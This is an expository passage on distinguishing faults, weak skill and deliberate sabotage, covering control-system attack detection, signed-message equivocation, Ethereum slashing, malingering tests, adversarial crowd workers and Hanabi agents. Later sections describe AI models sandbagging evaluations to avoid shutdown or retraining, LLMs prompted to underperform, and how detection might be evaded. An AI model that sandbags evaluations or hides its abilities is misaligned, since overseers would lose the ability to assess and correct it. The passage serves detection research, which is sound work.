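Another clue is the route by which a disturbance enters a machine. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, consider a machine whose state $x$ changes over time according to

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + \eta.$$

Here $u$ is the command to the actuators (the motors and valves that move the machine). The matrix $A$ describes how the machine behaves without commands, $B$ describes how commands affect it, and $\eta$ is any effect that the model does not explain. An attacker who tampers with the commands adds $\alpha$ to $u$, so $\eta = B\alpha$. A physical fault $f$ affects the machine through a different matrix, $E$, so $\eta = Ef$. Engineers can work out $E$ in advance by studying how the machine's parts fail.

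A filter runs a simulation alongside the machine and estimates $\eta$ from the corrections that keep the two in step. Roy and Dey then calculate

$$M = (\text{distance from } \eta \text{ to the nearest possible attack}) - (\text{distance from } \eta \text{ to the nearest possible fault}).$$

A negative $M$ indicates an attack and a positive $M$ a fault. If $M$ is zero, the two are indistinguishable.

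In their simulated example, the state has two components. Commands push these in the ratio 3 to 2, and faults push them in the ratio 2 to 5. An unexplained push of (6, 4) could come from a command and is 4.1 units from the nearest push a fault could produce, so $M = -4.1$ and the diagnosis is an attack. A push of (4, 10) gives $M = 6.1$, so the diagnosis is a fault. In the simulations, $M$ had the correct sign in both test cases once the filter had settled, but it was not positive for the first 0.2 seconds of the fault.

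The result assumes that the attacker can reach the commands but not the sensors, that the sensors measure the machine's whole state, and that attacks and faults never happen at the same time. The observer must know $E$ and a limit on the size of the unexplained push. An attacker who wants to imitate a fault must also know $E$. Roy and Dey give a formula for such "fault-mimicking" attacks, but the imitation is exact only if commands can push the machine in the same direction as the fault. In their example, commands can't do this because (3, 2) is not a multiple of (2, 5).

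But many ordinary actuator faults push in the same direction as a command. A motor that delivers half its power has the same effect as a hacker who halves the command. $M$ is zero if $E$ includes this fault, but if the engineers forgot to include it, $M$ is negative and they wrongly suspect an attack. Even a correct result identifies only the route, not the motive, so a software bug that corrupts commands looks like an attack by this measure, and a saboteur who loosens a bolt may look like a fault.

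### A detector at each end of the loop

An attacker who can alter both commands and sensor readings can hide the attack. In a typical control loop, a machine (the "plant") sends its measurements over a network to a controller, which sends back commands. In a covert attack, the attacker changes a command and then subtracts the effect of that change from the measurement before it reaches the controller, so the controller receives exactly the measurement it expected.

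In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) put a detector at each end of the network. Each detector calculates a residual, the difference between the value that arrives and the value a model predicted.

1. The detector beside the controller has a model of the plant. It predicts the measurement from the command that the controller sent, and subtracts this prediction from the measurement that arrives.
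2. The detector beside the plant has a copy of the controller. It predicts the command from the plant's actual measurement, before the network carries that measurement away, and subtracts this prediction from the command that arrives.
3. Each detector computes $J = r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r$, where $r$ is its residual and $\Sigma$ describes the usual noise. It raises an alarm if $J$ exceeds a threshold.
4. The combination of alarms gives the diagnosis.

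| Alarm beside the controller | Alarm beside the plant | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fault |
| No | Yes | Stealthy attack |
| Yes | Yes | Fault and stealthy attack |
| No | No | Neither |

Suppose a controller orders a robot to move forward 1 meter, but the wheels slip and the robot moves only 0.5 meters. The controller's side predicted a position of 1 and receives 0.5, so its residual is −0.5. The controller then orders another 0.5 meters. The copy beside the robot also has the robot's position as 0.5 and predicts this command, so its residual is 0. This is the pattern of a fault, since an honest controller responded correctly to an unexpected measurement.

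Now suppose the wheels work, but an attacker changes "forward 1" to "forward 3" and later changes the reported position from 3 to 1. On the controller's side, the expected and received positions are both 1, so the attack goes undetected there. At the copy beside the robot, the expected command is "forward 1" but the received command is "forward 3", which gives a residual of 2 and the pattern of a stealthy attack.

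In Xue and colleagues' drone simulation, the alarms matched the table for a fault, a covert attack and both together. They also adjusted the controller's settings to make attacks show up more strongly in the plant-side residual, which improved detection of covert attacks on both the drone and a simulated electrical circuit. The table failed when a fault coincided with a replay attack, in which the attacker records normal measurements and plays them back while changing the commands. The old measurements hid the fault, so only the plant-side alarm went off, which the table would have classified as an attack without a fault.

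Xue and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows both models cannot fool both detectors just by adding signals to the commands and measurements. To stay hidden from both, those signals would have to satisfy as many independent equations as there are unknowns, and the only solution is no attack. The proof assumes a linear system without noise and does not cover replay attacks. In a noisy system, a small enough attack would stay below both thresholds. The copy of the controller must also be given the target, so Xue and colleagues restrict the method to targets that are fixed or follow a set pattern.

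The diagnosis also depends on the attacker being stealthy. A crude attacker who alters only the measurement would set off both alarms, which the table lists as an attack together with a nonexistent fault. An attacker who damages the sensor by hand would set off only the controller-side alarm and so be mistaken for a fault. To use the method on a teammate, an observer would need a copy of the policy that a loyal teammate would follow, which is easy to get for a thermostat but which nobody has for a human scout.

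### Two signatures for one step

Messages can carry evidence that does not depend on a model of the sender. An agent signs a message digitally by combining it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone who holds the secret key can produce it. A scout that signs "left" can't plausibly deny it later. If it sends one teammate a signed "left" for round 7 and another a signed "right" for the same round, the two teammates can compare messages and prove that it contradicted itself. Signing two conflicting messages where the rules allow only one is called equivocation.

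In November 2026, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, presented a theorem that treats equivocation as proof of malice. Their setting is a team of language-model agents that pass a task along a chain. Each agent does part of the work and sends the rest on in a signed message. The message contains the task's identifier, the step number, the time and a hash of the previous message, which is a short code that identifies its contents. If an auditor holds two different messages with the same task, step and sender, and both signatures are valid, the theorem concludes that the sender is malicious, except with negligible probability. The proof has four steps:

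1. An honest agent keeps a record of the steps it has accepted and refuses to accept the same one twice.
2. It therefore signs at most one message for each step.
3. If the sender were honest, it would not have signed at least one of the auditor's two messages.
4. Somebody would then have had to forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash, and both are practically impossible.

The proof assumes that signatures and hashes are secure and that each public key belongs to the right agent. Laws and colleagues also assume throughout that malicious agents do not collude and that the auditor is trustworthy. The most important assumption for telling malice from faults is that every agent is either malicious or follows the protocol perfectly, which excludes agents that break the protocol because of a fault.

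Suppose a loyal agent signs its message for step 7, crashes, and restarts from a backup made before step 7. If the task arrives again, the agent finds no record of it, does the work again and signs a second message. Even if the answer is the same, the time in the message is different, so the auditor holds two different messages with valid signatures. The two messages prove only that the agent broke the protocol or that someone else has its key, but by the theorem the agent is malicious.

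Laws and colleagues treat silence similarly. If a task misses its deadline, they prove that at least one of the two agents at the last recorded handover is malicious. The proof assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive and that honest agents always reply in time, so an agent with a dead battery would count as malicious. When a signature fails its check, the auditor suspects both the sender and the receiver, because it can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation. Over time, a malicious agent should stand out because it is involved in more of these disputes than any other agent.

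Checking for equivocation also catches only agents that contradict themselves. The saboteur scout from the two-door example signs one false word per round and never contradicts itself, so its signatures provide no evidence against it. To detect attacks that obey the protocol, Laws and colleagues rely on a language-model auditor that reads the messages.

### Accidental equivocation on Ethereum

The blockchain Ethereum punishes equivocation automatically, which makes it a good test of whether equivocation implies malice. Its validators are computers that propose blocks of transactions and vote on them in signed messages, and their owners have put down a deposit in ether, Ethereum's currency. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists three offenses: signing two different blocks for the same time slot, signing two different votes with the same target, and signing a vote that "surrounds" an earlier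 one and so contradicts it. The penalty, called slashing, expels the validator from the network and takes part of its deposit. The network can act only after someone includes the evidence in a block, as eth2book's *Part 2* explains.

On September 10, 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, a company that runs validators for other people. The most detailed first-hand account is the *Post-Mortem* (2025) by SSV Labs, which works on software that splits the running of a validator among several operators. SSV Labs detected the slashings at 13:17 UTC and contacted Ankr, which shut down the affected operators at 13:45. Two hours later, Ankr confirmed that the cause was a second copy of the validators, which it had mistakenly run outside SSV's system during maintenance. The two copies used the same keys and signed conflicting votes.

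These signatures were genuine and the votes did conflict, so an auditor reasoning as in the theorem would have called all 39 validators malicious. Other evidence pointed to a fault. SSV Labs' logs contained no double signing, so the extra votes must have come from somewhere else. Theft of the keys remained possible until Ankr explained what it had done.

SSV Labs has an interest in clearing its software, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a page by a community of Ethereum validators, also attributes the slashings to operator error, and Ankr had no obvious reason to accept blame for someone else's mistake. The accounts differ on some details. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* counts one more validator, which Ethereum had slashed about an hour and a half earlier. SSV Labs was still investigating that case with the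 validator's owner when it published its account. Unlock Blockchain (2025) reports that another provider, Allnodes, caused part of the incident by accidentally duplicating validator setups during a migration. SSV Labs does not mention Allnodes. Unlock Blockchain estimates the loss at about 0.3 ether, or $1,300, per validator.

Something similar happened on another blockchain, Solana, in September 2022. According to Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, a validator's main machine and its spare became active at the same time under the same identity and proposed different blocks, which triggered a network outage. Helius calls duplicate blocks a type of "malicious behavior" just before giving this example, which was an accident. The software now shuts down if it detects a second copy of itself.

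Safeguards like this make equivocation better evidence of malice, because they make honest accidents rarer. The strength of that evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a malicious agent is to equivocate than an honest one. Suppose half of malicious agents equivocate and one honest agent in 1,000 does so by accident. The likelihood ratio is then 500. But if only one agent in 10,000 is malicious, accidental equivocators still outnumber malicious ones by about 20 to 1. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate. Unlock Blockchain reports that Ethereum has slashed fewer than 500 of its 1.2 million validators, but this total does not separate accidents from attacks. The 39 slashings also came from a single mistake, so they can't be counted as 39 independent accidents.

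### Faults in the observer

Sometimes the teammate has behaved normally and the fault is in the observer. In *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, He and Li (2022) studied violations of Ethereum's rules using data from Beaconcha.in, a website that shows activity on the network. They found that more than 75% of the violations had gone unpunished. If accurate, this would be a serious problem, because Ethereum relies on penalties to keep validators honest. He and Li said they were still checking whether the cause was Ethereum's design or bugs in the website.

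Further investigation showed that every apparent unpunished violation was a recording error by the website, which had mishandled unusual cases in the way validators reach agreement. MigaLabs, which indexes Ethereum data, found that the same site also showed two validators as having been slashed twice, which is impossible under Ethereum's rules.

The same thing can happen to the scout's partner. If the wires in the partner's receiver are swapped, the scout's honest "right" arrives as "left", and the partner may accuse a scout that is not faulty, unconventional or malicious. Signatures offer some protection, because the partner can show the original message to a third party, who will read "right". For the same reason, an auditor should insist on seeing both signed messages before accusing anyone of equivocation, rather than rely on a database record of them.

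Residuals don't offer this protection, because an error in the observer's model produces a residual just as an error in the machine does. Suppose an engineer using Xue and colleagues' method updates the controller but forgets to update the copy beside the plant. The controller's commands no longer match the copy's, but the plant responds to them normally. Only the plant-side alarm goes off, so the method diagnoses a stealthy attack.

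## Telling deliberate failure from weak skill

An engineer may find nothing wrong with a scout's sensor or messages and still see the scout repeatedly name the wrong door. The scout may be bad at reading clues, or it may be failing on purpose. A scout that only guesses names the correct door half of the time, and one that reads clues even slightly well does better. A scout can be wrong much more than half of the time only if its answers depend on where the supplies are.

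### Scoring below chance

If a scout guesses, its probability of being wrong ten times in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%.$$

About one honest guesser in 1,000 will be wrong ten times in a row. The weak scout from the two-door example, which is right 60% of the time, would do this about once in 9,500 attempts, and a saboteur that knows the answer and always lies would do it every time. Ten wrong answers in a row therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favor of this saboteur over a guesser.

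Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, applied this reasoning to a 41-year-old man in Japan who had admitted stealing a few million yen. The man had a certificate of mild intellectual disability and answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji suspected him of malingering (faking or exaggerating a condition for gain), so he was shown two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose 70 yen over 100, then 30 yen over 51, and was wrong in every one of more than ten trials.

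In both of those trials he chose the set with more coins, so he might have believed that more coins meant more money. Tsuji guarded against this by varying whether the more valuable set had more or fewer coins and which side it was on, so that someone following a simple rule about number or position would have been right some of the time. Tsuji concluded that the man could add three-digit numbers and was hiding it.

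The examinee doesn't have to be wrong every time. Another of Tsuji's suspects began to mix in correct answers after a while, but still got only 5 of 22 right. The table gives the probability that a guesser would do this badly or worse.

| Trials | Correct answers | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 22 | 5 | 0.8% |

Such a score shows that information about the correct answer influenced the choices, but it doesn't quite show that the examinee believed the correct answer. Suppose a scout always takes footprints at a door as a sign that somebody has carried the supplies out, when footprints usually lead to supplies. This scout will be wrong most of the time despite trying its best. The test works well for coins and colors because an examiner can choose questions on which honest misunderstandings don't consistently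 lead to the wrong answer.

### People who mix right and wrong answers

Psychologists call this kind of examination a forced-choice test. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40–60% of people who feign a deficit and clears about 95% of genuine cases. It misses so many feigners because about 45–50% of them realize that a very low score would look suspicious and mix right and wrong answers to score near 50%. About 40% of feigners avoid the correct answers.

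Orthey and colleagues asked 84 students to feign red-green color blindness and warned them that tests would follow. In each of 100 trials, a student saw a red and a green square and had to click on the green one. The researchers excluded five students who disregarded the instructions. Seventy-three of the remaining 79 said they had deliberately mixed right and wrong answers. The researchers then compared these 73 with 10,000 computer-generated sets of random guesses, which stood in for people who really could not tell the colors apart.

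For 36 of the 73 students, the squares varied from solid to faint. The variation would make no difference to someone who sees both colors as gray, but a feigner might think that even a color-blind person would notice a very strong color. The researchers therefore checked whether a student's accuracy changed with the strength of the color. They also counted how often each student switched between right and wrong answers, because people who try to produce a random sequence switch about 60% of the time, while a truly random sequence would switch 50% of the time.

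Each result below is the probability that a randomly chosen feigner looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Evidence | Solid squares only | Solid and faint squares |
|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Frequent switching | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy that depends on color strength | not applicable | 0.70 |

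The total score was useless for telling feigners from guessers when the squares were solid. When the squares varied, it was misleading, since feigners tended to get slightly more answers right than guessers. A difference in switching is hard to detect without a long test. In 100 answers, a guesser switches about 50 times, give or take 5, while a person who switches 60% of the time switches about 59 times. In 12 answers, the expected numbers are 5.5 and 6.6, and chance can easily hide the difference.

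The color-strength check flagged 27.8% of the feigners and 5% of the guessers, so it still missed most of the students who mixed their answers. The check depends on people having wrong ideas about the condition they are faking, and the switching test depends on their being bad at imitating chance, so neither would reliably catch a scout that decides by flipping a coin.

Varying a task's difficulty can sometimes also expose a feigner. Orthey and colleagues describe an older case in which a patient had to memorize a five-digit number and then pick it out from two options after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old child scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays, which suggests that he deliberately failed more often when the task seemed harder.

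### Poor scores that are still above chance

Few people who do badly on these tests score below chance. Clinicians therefore also use cut-off scores, such as 45 out of 50 on a test that people with serious brain injuries usually pass. Bigler (2014), in *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, accepts a score well below chance as proof of intent but objects to treating every score under the cut-off the same way. Someone who scores 44 fails despite answering 88% of the questions correctly. In some studies, up to 20% of brain-injured patients score between chance and the cut-off.

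One of Bigler's patients had severe brain damage from a car crash, including bleeding in a frontal lobe. His family said that he had lost his drive, and a questionnaire indicated depression. He scored 78% on a test with a cut-off of 85%. He was also involved in a lawsuit, which might have given him a reason to exaggerate. His score alone can't show whether he was exaggerating, unable to concentrate or simply indifferent.

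A teammate's record can be just as hard to interpret. A scout that could be right every time but lies in 40% of episodes has the same success rate as the scout that misreads clues. Its lies lose the team 0.4 points per episode on average, but its score stays well above chance.

### Estimating skill and intention separately

Companies often pay large numbers of people on the internet to label images, a practice known as crowdsourcing. Some of these workers are careless or malicious, and the company usually doesn't know the correct labels. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, give each worker one number for skill and a separate label, honest or adversarial, for intention. The probability that a worker can solve a task is

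$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(d-\delta)}},$$

where $d$ is the worker's skill, $\delta$ is the task's difficulty and $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. A worker who can't solve the task guesses among its $K$ options. One who can solve it gives the correct answer if honest and a random wrong answer if adversarial. The probabilities of a correct answer are therefore

$$P_{\text{honest}} = p + \frac{1-p}{K}, \qquad P_{\text{adversarial}} = \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

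With two options and a skill level of $p = 0.8$, an honest worker is right 90% of the time and an adversary 10%. With $p = 0.1$, the figures are 55% and 45%. An observer who knows the correct answers and the workers' skill would need about 4 answers on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for skilled workers, but about 340 for unskilled ones. If $p$ is zero, the observer can't infer the worker's intention from any number of answers.

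In practice, the observer has to estimate skills, intentions, difficulties and correct answers all at once. Kurve and colleagues do this by repeated improvement:

1. Start with rough estimates of the workers' skills and intentions and the tasks' difficulties.
2. Use these to calculate how probable each option is to be the correct answer to each task.
3. Label each worker honest or adversarial, whichever makes that worker's answers more probable.
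4. Adjust the skills and difficulties to make the answers more probable still, and alternate between this step and the labeling until neither changes.
5. Return to step 2 with the new estimates, and stop when they settle.

The company can mix in a few probe tasks whose answers it already knows, without telling the workers which ones they are. These tasks make the procedure less likely to settle on a poor set of estimates.

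An adversary who is reliably wrong can be useful to a partner who knows this. Suppose two honest scouts, each right 60% of the time, say "left", and so does an adversary who is right only 10% of the time. A simple vote would pick "left". But the two honest reports favor "left" by only 2.25 to 1, while the adversary's report favors "right" by 9 to 1. Together, the three reports favor "right" by 4 to 1, so the partner should open the right-hand door. With more than two options, a known liar is less helpful because a wrong answer rules out only one of them.

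Kurve and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated workers, programs of varying quality that classified handwritten digits. They then replaced 10% of the workers with adversaries of the same skill. Average errors per batch of 100 tasks rose from 23.8 to 45.2 under simple voting, but fell from 9.4 to 5.2 under the skill-and-intention model.

The model did less well on skin-disease diagnoses, where the average worker was right only about 20% of the time. Adding adversaries raised its errors from 24.2 to 32.4 when it had no probe tasks, but lowered them from 8.6 to 7.4 when it had ten. The adversaries in all of these experiments followed the model's own formula, so the method had an accurate description of how they would lie.

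Kurve and colleagues also describe a "crafty" adversary, which they did not test. It answers easy tasks correctly and lies only on harder ones that it can solve. Suppose a crafty scout can solve two-choice tasks up to difficulty 8 but answers honestly only up to 5. On tasks between 5 and 8 it scores near zero, while an honest scout with a skill of 5 scores close to 50%. The two perform alike on all other tasks, so a tester has to compare them on tasks in that range. If the crafty scout guesses there instead of lying, its record matches the honest scout's at every difficulty.

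### Finding out which group is honest

Suppose four scouts always agree about the door and two others always name the opposite one. The four may be honest and the two lying, or the other way around. Swapping the labels "honest" and "lying" and reversing every supposedly correct answer leaves the reports unchanged, so the reports can't show which group is lying. Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs create the same ambiguity for a single agent.

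Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, show what extra information is enough. Their method measures how often each pair of workers agrees. If honest workers make their mistakes independently, their agreement rates follow a simple pattern, which a group of coordinated adversaries usually disturbs. The method uses this to split the workers into two groups. It then needs one of two facts to decide which group is honest:

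- If most workers are honest, the larger group is the honest one. This works only while adversaries make up less than half of the crowd.
- If the company knows one worker to be honest, the group containing that worker is the honest one. The adversaries may then outnumber the honest workers, although the theory still requires more than $K^2$ honest workers, or at least ten for a task with three options.

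In a simulation with 60 workers and 5,000 three-option tasks, the adversaries agreed on a wrong answer for some tasks and answered the rest correctly. The method found almost all of the adversaries. It had more trouble when they imitated honest mistakes on the tasks they were not attacking. If they attacked only a small share of the tasks, the method put everybody in one group and detected no adversaries.

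The method might also classify honest scouts as adversaries. It assumes that honest mistakes are independent, but honest scouts who learned from the same faulty handbook would make the same errors. A trusted scout would not necessarily prevent the misclassification, because the method would still put these scouts in a separate group if their answers followed a different pattern from the trusted scout's.

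### AI systems that hide what they can do

Developers test AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, which could give a model a reason to do badly on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that wants to do what the tests measure as dangerous. In the simulations, the agent faces 50 tests and in each chooses one of five actions, whose average danger scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. If its total score reaches a limit, the developer shuts it down or retrains it. Otherwise, the developer releases it, and it can choose its favorite action for a further period.

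The agent's best plan is to hold back. With a limit of 1,000, it chose its most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests and then mixed in safer ones. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to begin with a run of high scores. Dyer and colleagues turn this difference into a test based on the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{always the least dangerous action})}{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{the best sandbagging plan})}.$$

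A high value of $\Lambda$ suggests incompetence and a low value suggests sandbagging. With a limit of 500, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly in 10,000 simulated runs of each kind. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless if the agent expected even 100 steps of freedom. One score of 90 would nearly use up that limit, so the sandbagger has to choose the safest action almost all the time, as the incompetent agent does. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest hiding from the agent how strict the limit is.

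Dyer and colleagues define incompetence in a way that makes the problem easier. A real agent with weak skill might attempt the dangerous tasks and occasionally succeed, earning high scores that the simulated incompetent agent would rarely get. The test also assumes that the sandbagger follows the best plan for this game. They acknowledge that an agent aware of the test might choose a different plan to avoid detection.

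### Models that fall back on a favorite letter

In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli tried the below-chance test on three small language models: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would score 10%. When Cacioli told the models to "deliberately underperform", none scored significantly below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6%.

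Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama followed it, but by favoring certain letters, with E and F making up 58% of its answers. When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. Both models could evidently identify correct answers and avoid them, but the instruction to underperform did not make them do so.

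The questions had their options in a fixed order, so Llama might have preferred E and F because of their content rather than their position. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the experiment with the options rotated. Llama still chose E about half the time. It scored 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% when it was trying its best.

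The below-chance test needs correct answers in varied positions, as in Tsuji's examination. Anyone who tested Llama only on questions with the answer at A might have concluded that it was avoiding correct answers. Likewise, a scout that always says "left" would score zero if the supplies were always on the right. The evidence for Llama's letter preference is clearer across all questions than on individual ones. Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the mark of a fixed preference.

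A further experiment shows that a model told to fail can easily end up answering as if it were ignorant. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) told two Llama models to work out the correct answer and then avoid it. One chose option I for 99.9% of its answers and the other for 87.4%. Both also chose I every time when they were given the answer format without a question. The first model scored 9.9%, which is what guessing would score, even though it almost always chose the same letter.

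A model with a letter preference could still give answers that depended on the questions. Under a plain instruction to sandbag, the same two models chose their favorite letters 49.6% and 64.3% of the time, but they still did better on the questions that are easier for them when they answer honestly. A screen for unusual letter patterns could therefore catch models that a score would miss. The screen raised no false alarms when Cacioli told the two models to pick any option or gave them nonsense questions with real options, but those are only four cases. All of these models are small and far behind the strongest current systems. A more capable model might avoid the correct answers instead of favoring a letter, which would leave no letter preference to detect.

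### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

A sandbagger may get the right total score with the wrong mix of answers. Psychologists who design exams use item response theory, which predicts success on each question from the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty, using the same curve as Kurve and colleagues. Suppose an examinee should pass an easy question 88% of the time and a hard one 12% of the time. The probability of passing only the easy one is about 78%, while the probability of passing only the hard one is about 1.4%. Both results score one out of two, but the second is about 55 times less likely.

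Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such unlikely patterns in a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, which made the models appear stricter than usual. The experiment therefore concerned altered behavior more than hidden skill. The detection threshold was set to flag 10% of unaltered models.

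| Where the model became more cautious | Flagged by its pattern of answers |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of requests | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| Everywhere | 35% |

A model that changes its behavior everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different level of caution. To catch it, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a new 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model. The two checks together detected 94–97% of altered models in each condition. But this requires a record from before the model began to pretend, which doesn't exist for a saboteur that has held back since joining the team.

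The rate of false alarms matters too. If one model in 100 were sandbagging, a pattern check that caught 90% of sandbaggers and wrongly flagged 10% of honest models would flag about 11 honest models for every sandbagger it caught. Unusual patterns can also have innocent causes, such as careless answering or uneven training. A scout trained only in snow might read difficult tracks in snow correctly and miss obvious ones in mud.

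### Knowledge without hostility

A deliberate wrong answer does not always come from a wish to do harm. The students in Orthey and colleagues' study failed on purpose because the researchers asked them to, in return for 5 euros or course credit. The language models that underperformed were following instructions. Tsuji's suspect had an obvious interest in avoiding punishment. Bigler notes that psychiatrists also recognize factitious disorder, in which a person fakes symptoms without any obvious reward.

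A teammate can score zero without meaning to, as the scout with swapped wires and the scout using the partner's-side code do. Suppose a partner starts out thinking that its teammate is equally likely to be either of these scouts, a guesser, or a saboteur that always lies. After ten wrong answers, the probability of a guesser falls from 25% to 0.03%, and the other three rise to 33% each. Another hundred wrong answers would leave the saboteur at 33%, because the two scouts would give the same wrong answers.

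## Telling sabotage from an unfamiliar convention

A partner that suspects swapped wires, an unfamiliar code or sabotage can learn more by having the scout play with someone else. If the scout does well with even one partner, weak skill is no longer a good explanation for its failures. Sabotage is harder to rule out, because a saboteur can also do well with some partners.

### How separately trained teams come to disagree

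Learning agents often pick up their conventions in self-play, practicing with copies of themselves or with a fixed training partner. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) explains how chance patterns in early play can become conventions. Early in training, a scout's words are nearly random, but it may happen to say "left" slightly more often when the supplies are on its right. Its partner learns to go to the scout's right on hearing "left", and the team scores. The reward makes the scout say "left" more often in that situation, which makes the partner surer of what the word means. In another training run, the scout may happen to say "left" more often when the supplies are on its left, and the same process can produce the opposite code.

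Cross-play, in which an agent plays with a partner trained separately, exposes the disagreement. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two teams as

$$XP = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(1,2) + J(2,1)\right],$$

where $J(1,2)$ is the return when the first player of team 1 joins the second player of team 2. Two door-opening teams with opposite codes each score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. A large gap between the two scores usually means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions, provided that they are competent. Wolski and colleagues therefore check self-play scores first. They trained 22 versions of one learning program and discarded 11 because their agents did badly even with their own partners.

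### Hanabi

The best-known evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each color in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one color or one number, and uses up one of eight tokens. Discarding recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three lives.

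Hanabi players have too few hint tokens to identify every card, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues found that separately trained agents did this in incompatible ways. One agent hinted a color to mean that its teammate could safely discard the fourth card, while another used the different colors to indicate which card to play.

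Bard and colleagues' most heavily trained two-player Hanabi agent averaged 22.7 points in self-play. When they paired ten such agents with one another, scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored essentially zero with every unfamiliar partner. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) summarizes the results as 20 to 22 points in self-play and 0 to 5 in cross-play. Bard and colleagues also paired a learned agent with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules rely on players never making certain moves. SmartBot crashed because the learned agent made such moves.

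A player who takes "discard this" to mean "play this" can lose three lives in a few turns and leave the team with a score of 0. A saboteur would do the same by playing three cards it knows don't fit.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because researchers have found ways to make separately trained agents agree. Other-Play discourages agents from basing conventions on arbitrary differences, such as red versus blue cards in Hanabi. Another method rewards agents during training for keeping their choices random, so that accidental early choices don't become conventions. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for a simple type of learner, a large enough reward of this kind makes every training run converge to the same policies, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. With a more practical learner, the method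 set a new record for cross-play between separately trained Hanabi agents.

Wolski and colleagues asked whether Other-Play would still work if different engineers programmed it. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from the same version of the program averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

The agents in these experiments all learned by the same general method. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of agents by self-play, with a larger reward for randomness in one group. In one of their test games, agents cooperated well within each group and not at all across groups. A low cross-play score is therefore weak evidence of sabotage if the teammate learned by ordinary self-play elsewhere, and stronger evidence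 if both agents were trained by a method that reliably produces the same conventions.

Some tasks require an arbitrary agreement. If "left" and "right" were meaningless sounds, a scout trained to treat them as interchangeable could not use them to tell its partner anything. Every such scout would be compatible with every partner, and every team would score 0.5.

### Agents that learn to ruin a stranger's game

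Researchers sometimes want agents with different conventions, because an agent that has practiced with many kinds of partner should cope better with a new one. One way to create them is to reward each new agent for scoring high with its own partner and low with the existing agents. Cui and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned to recognize when they weren't playing with their own partner, and then sabotaged the game by deliberately playing cards that didn't fit.

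The agents could sabotage the game instead of inventing a new way to play Hanabi. Sabotage lowers the cross-play score at least as much as a different convention does, and it doesn't lower the self-play score if the agent can tell self-play from cross-play. Cui and colleagues conclude that a low cross-play score can come from incompatible conventions, sabotage, or a brittle policy that fails when anything slightly unexpected happens.

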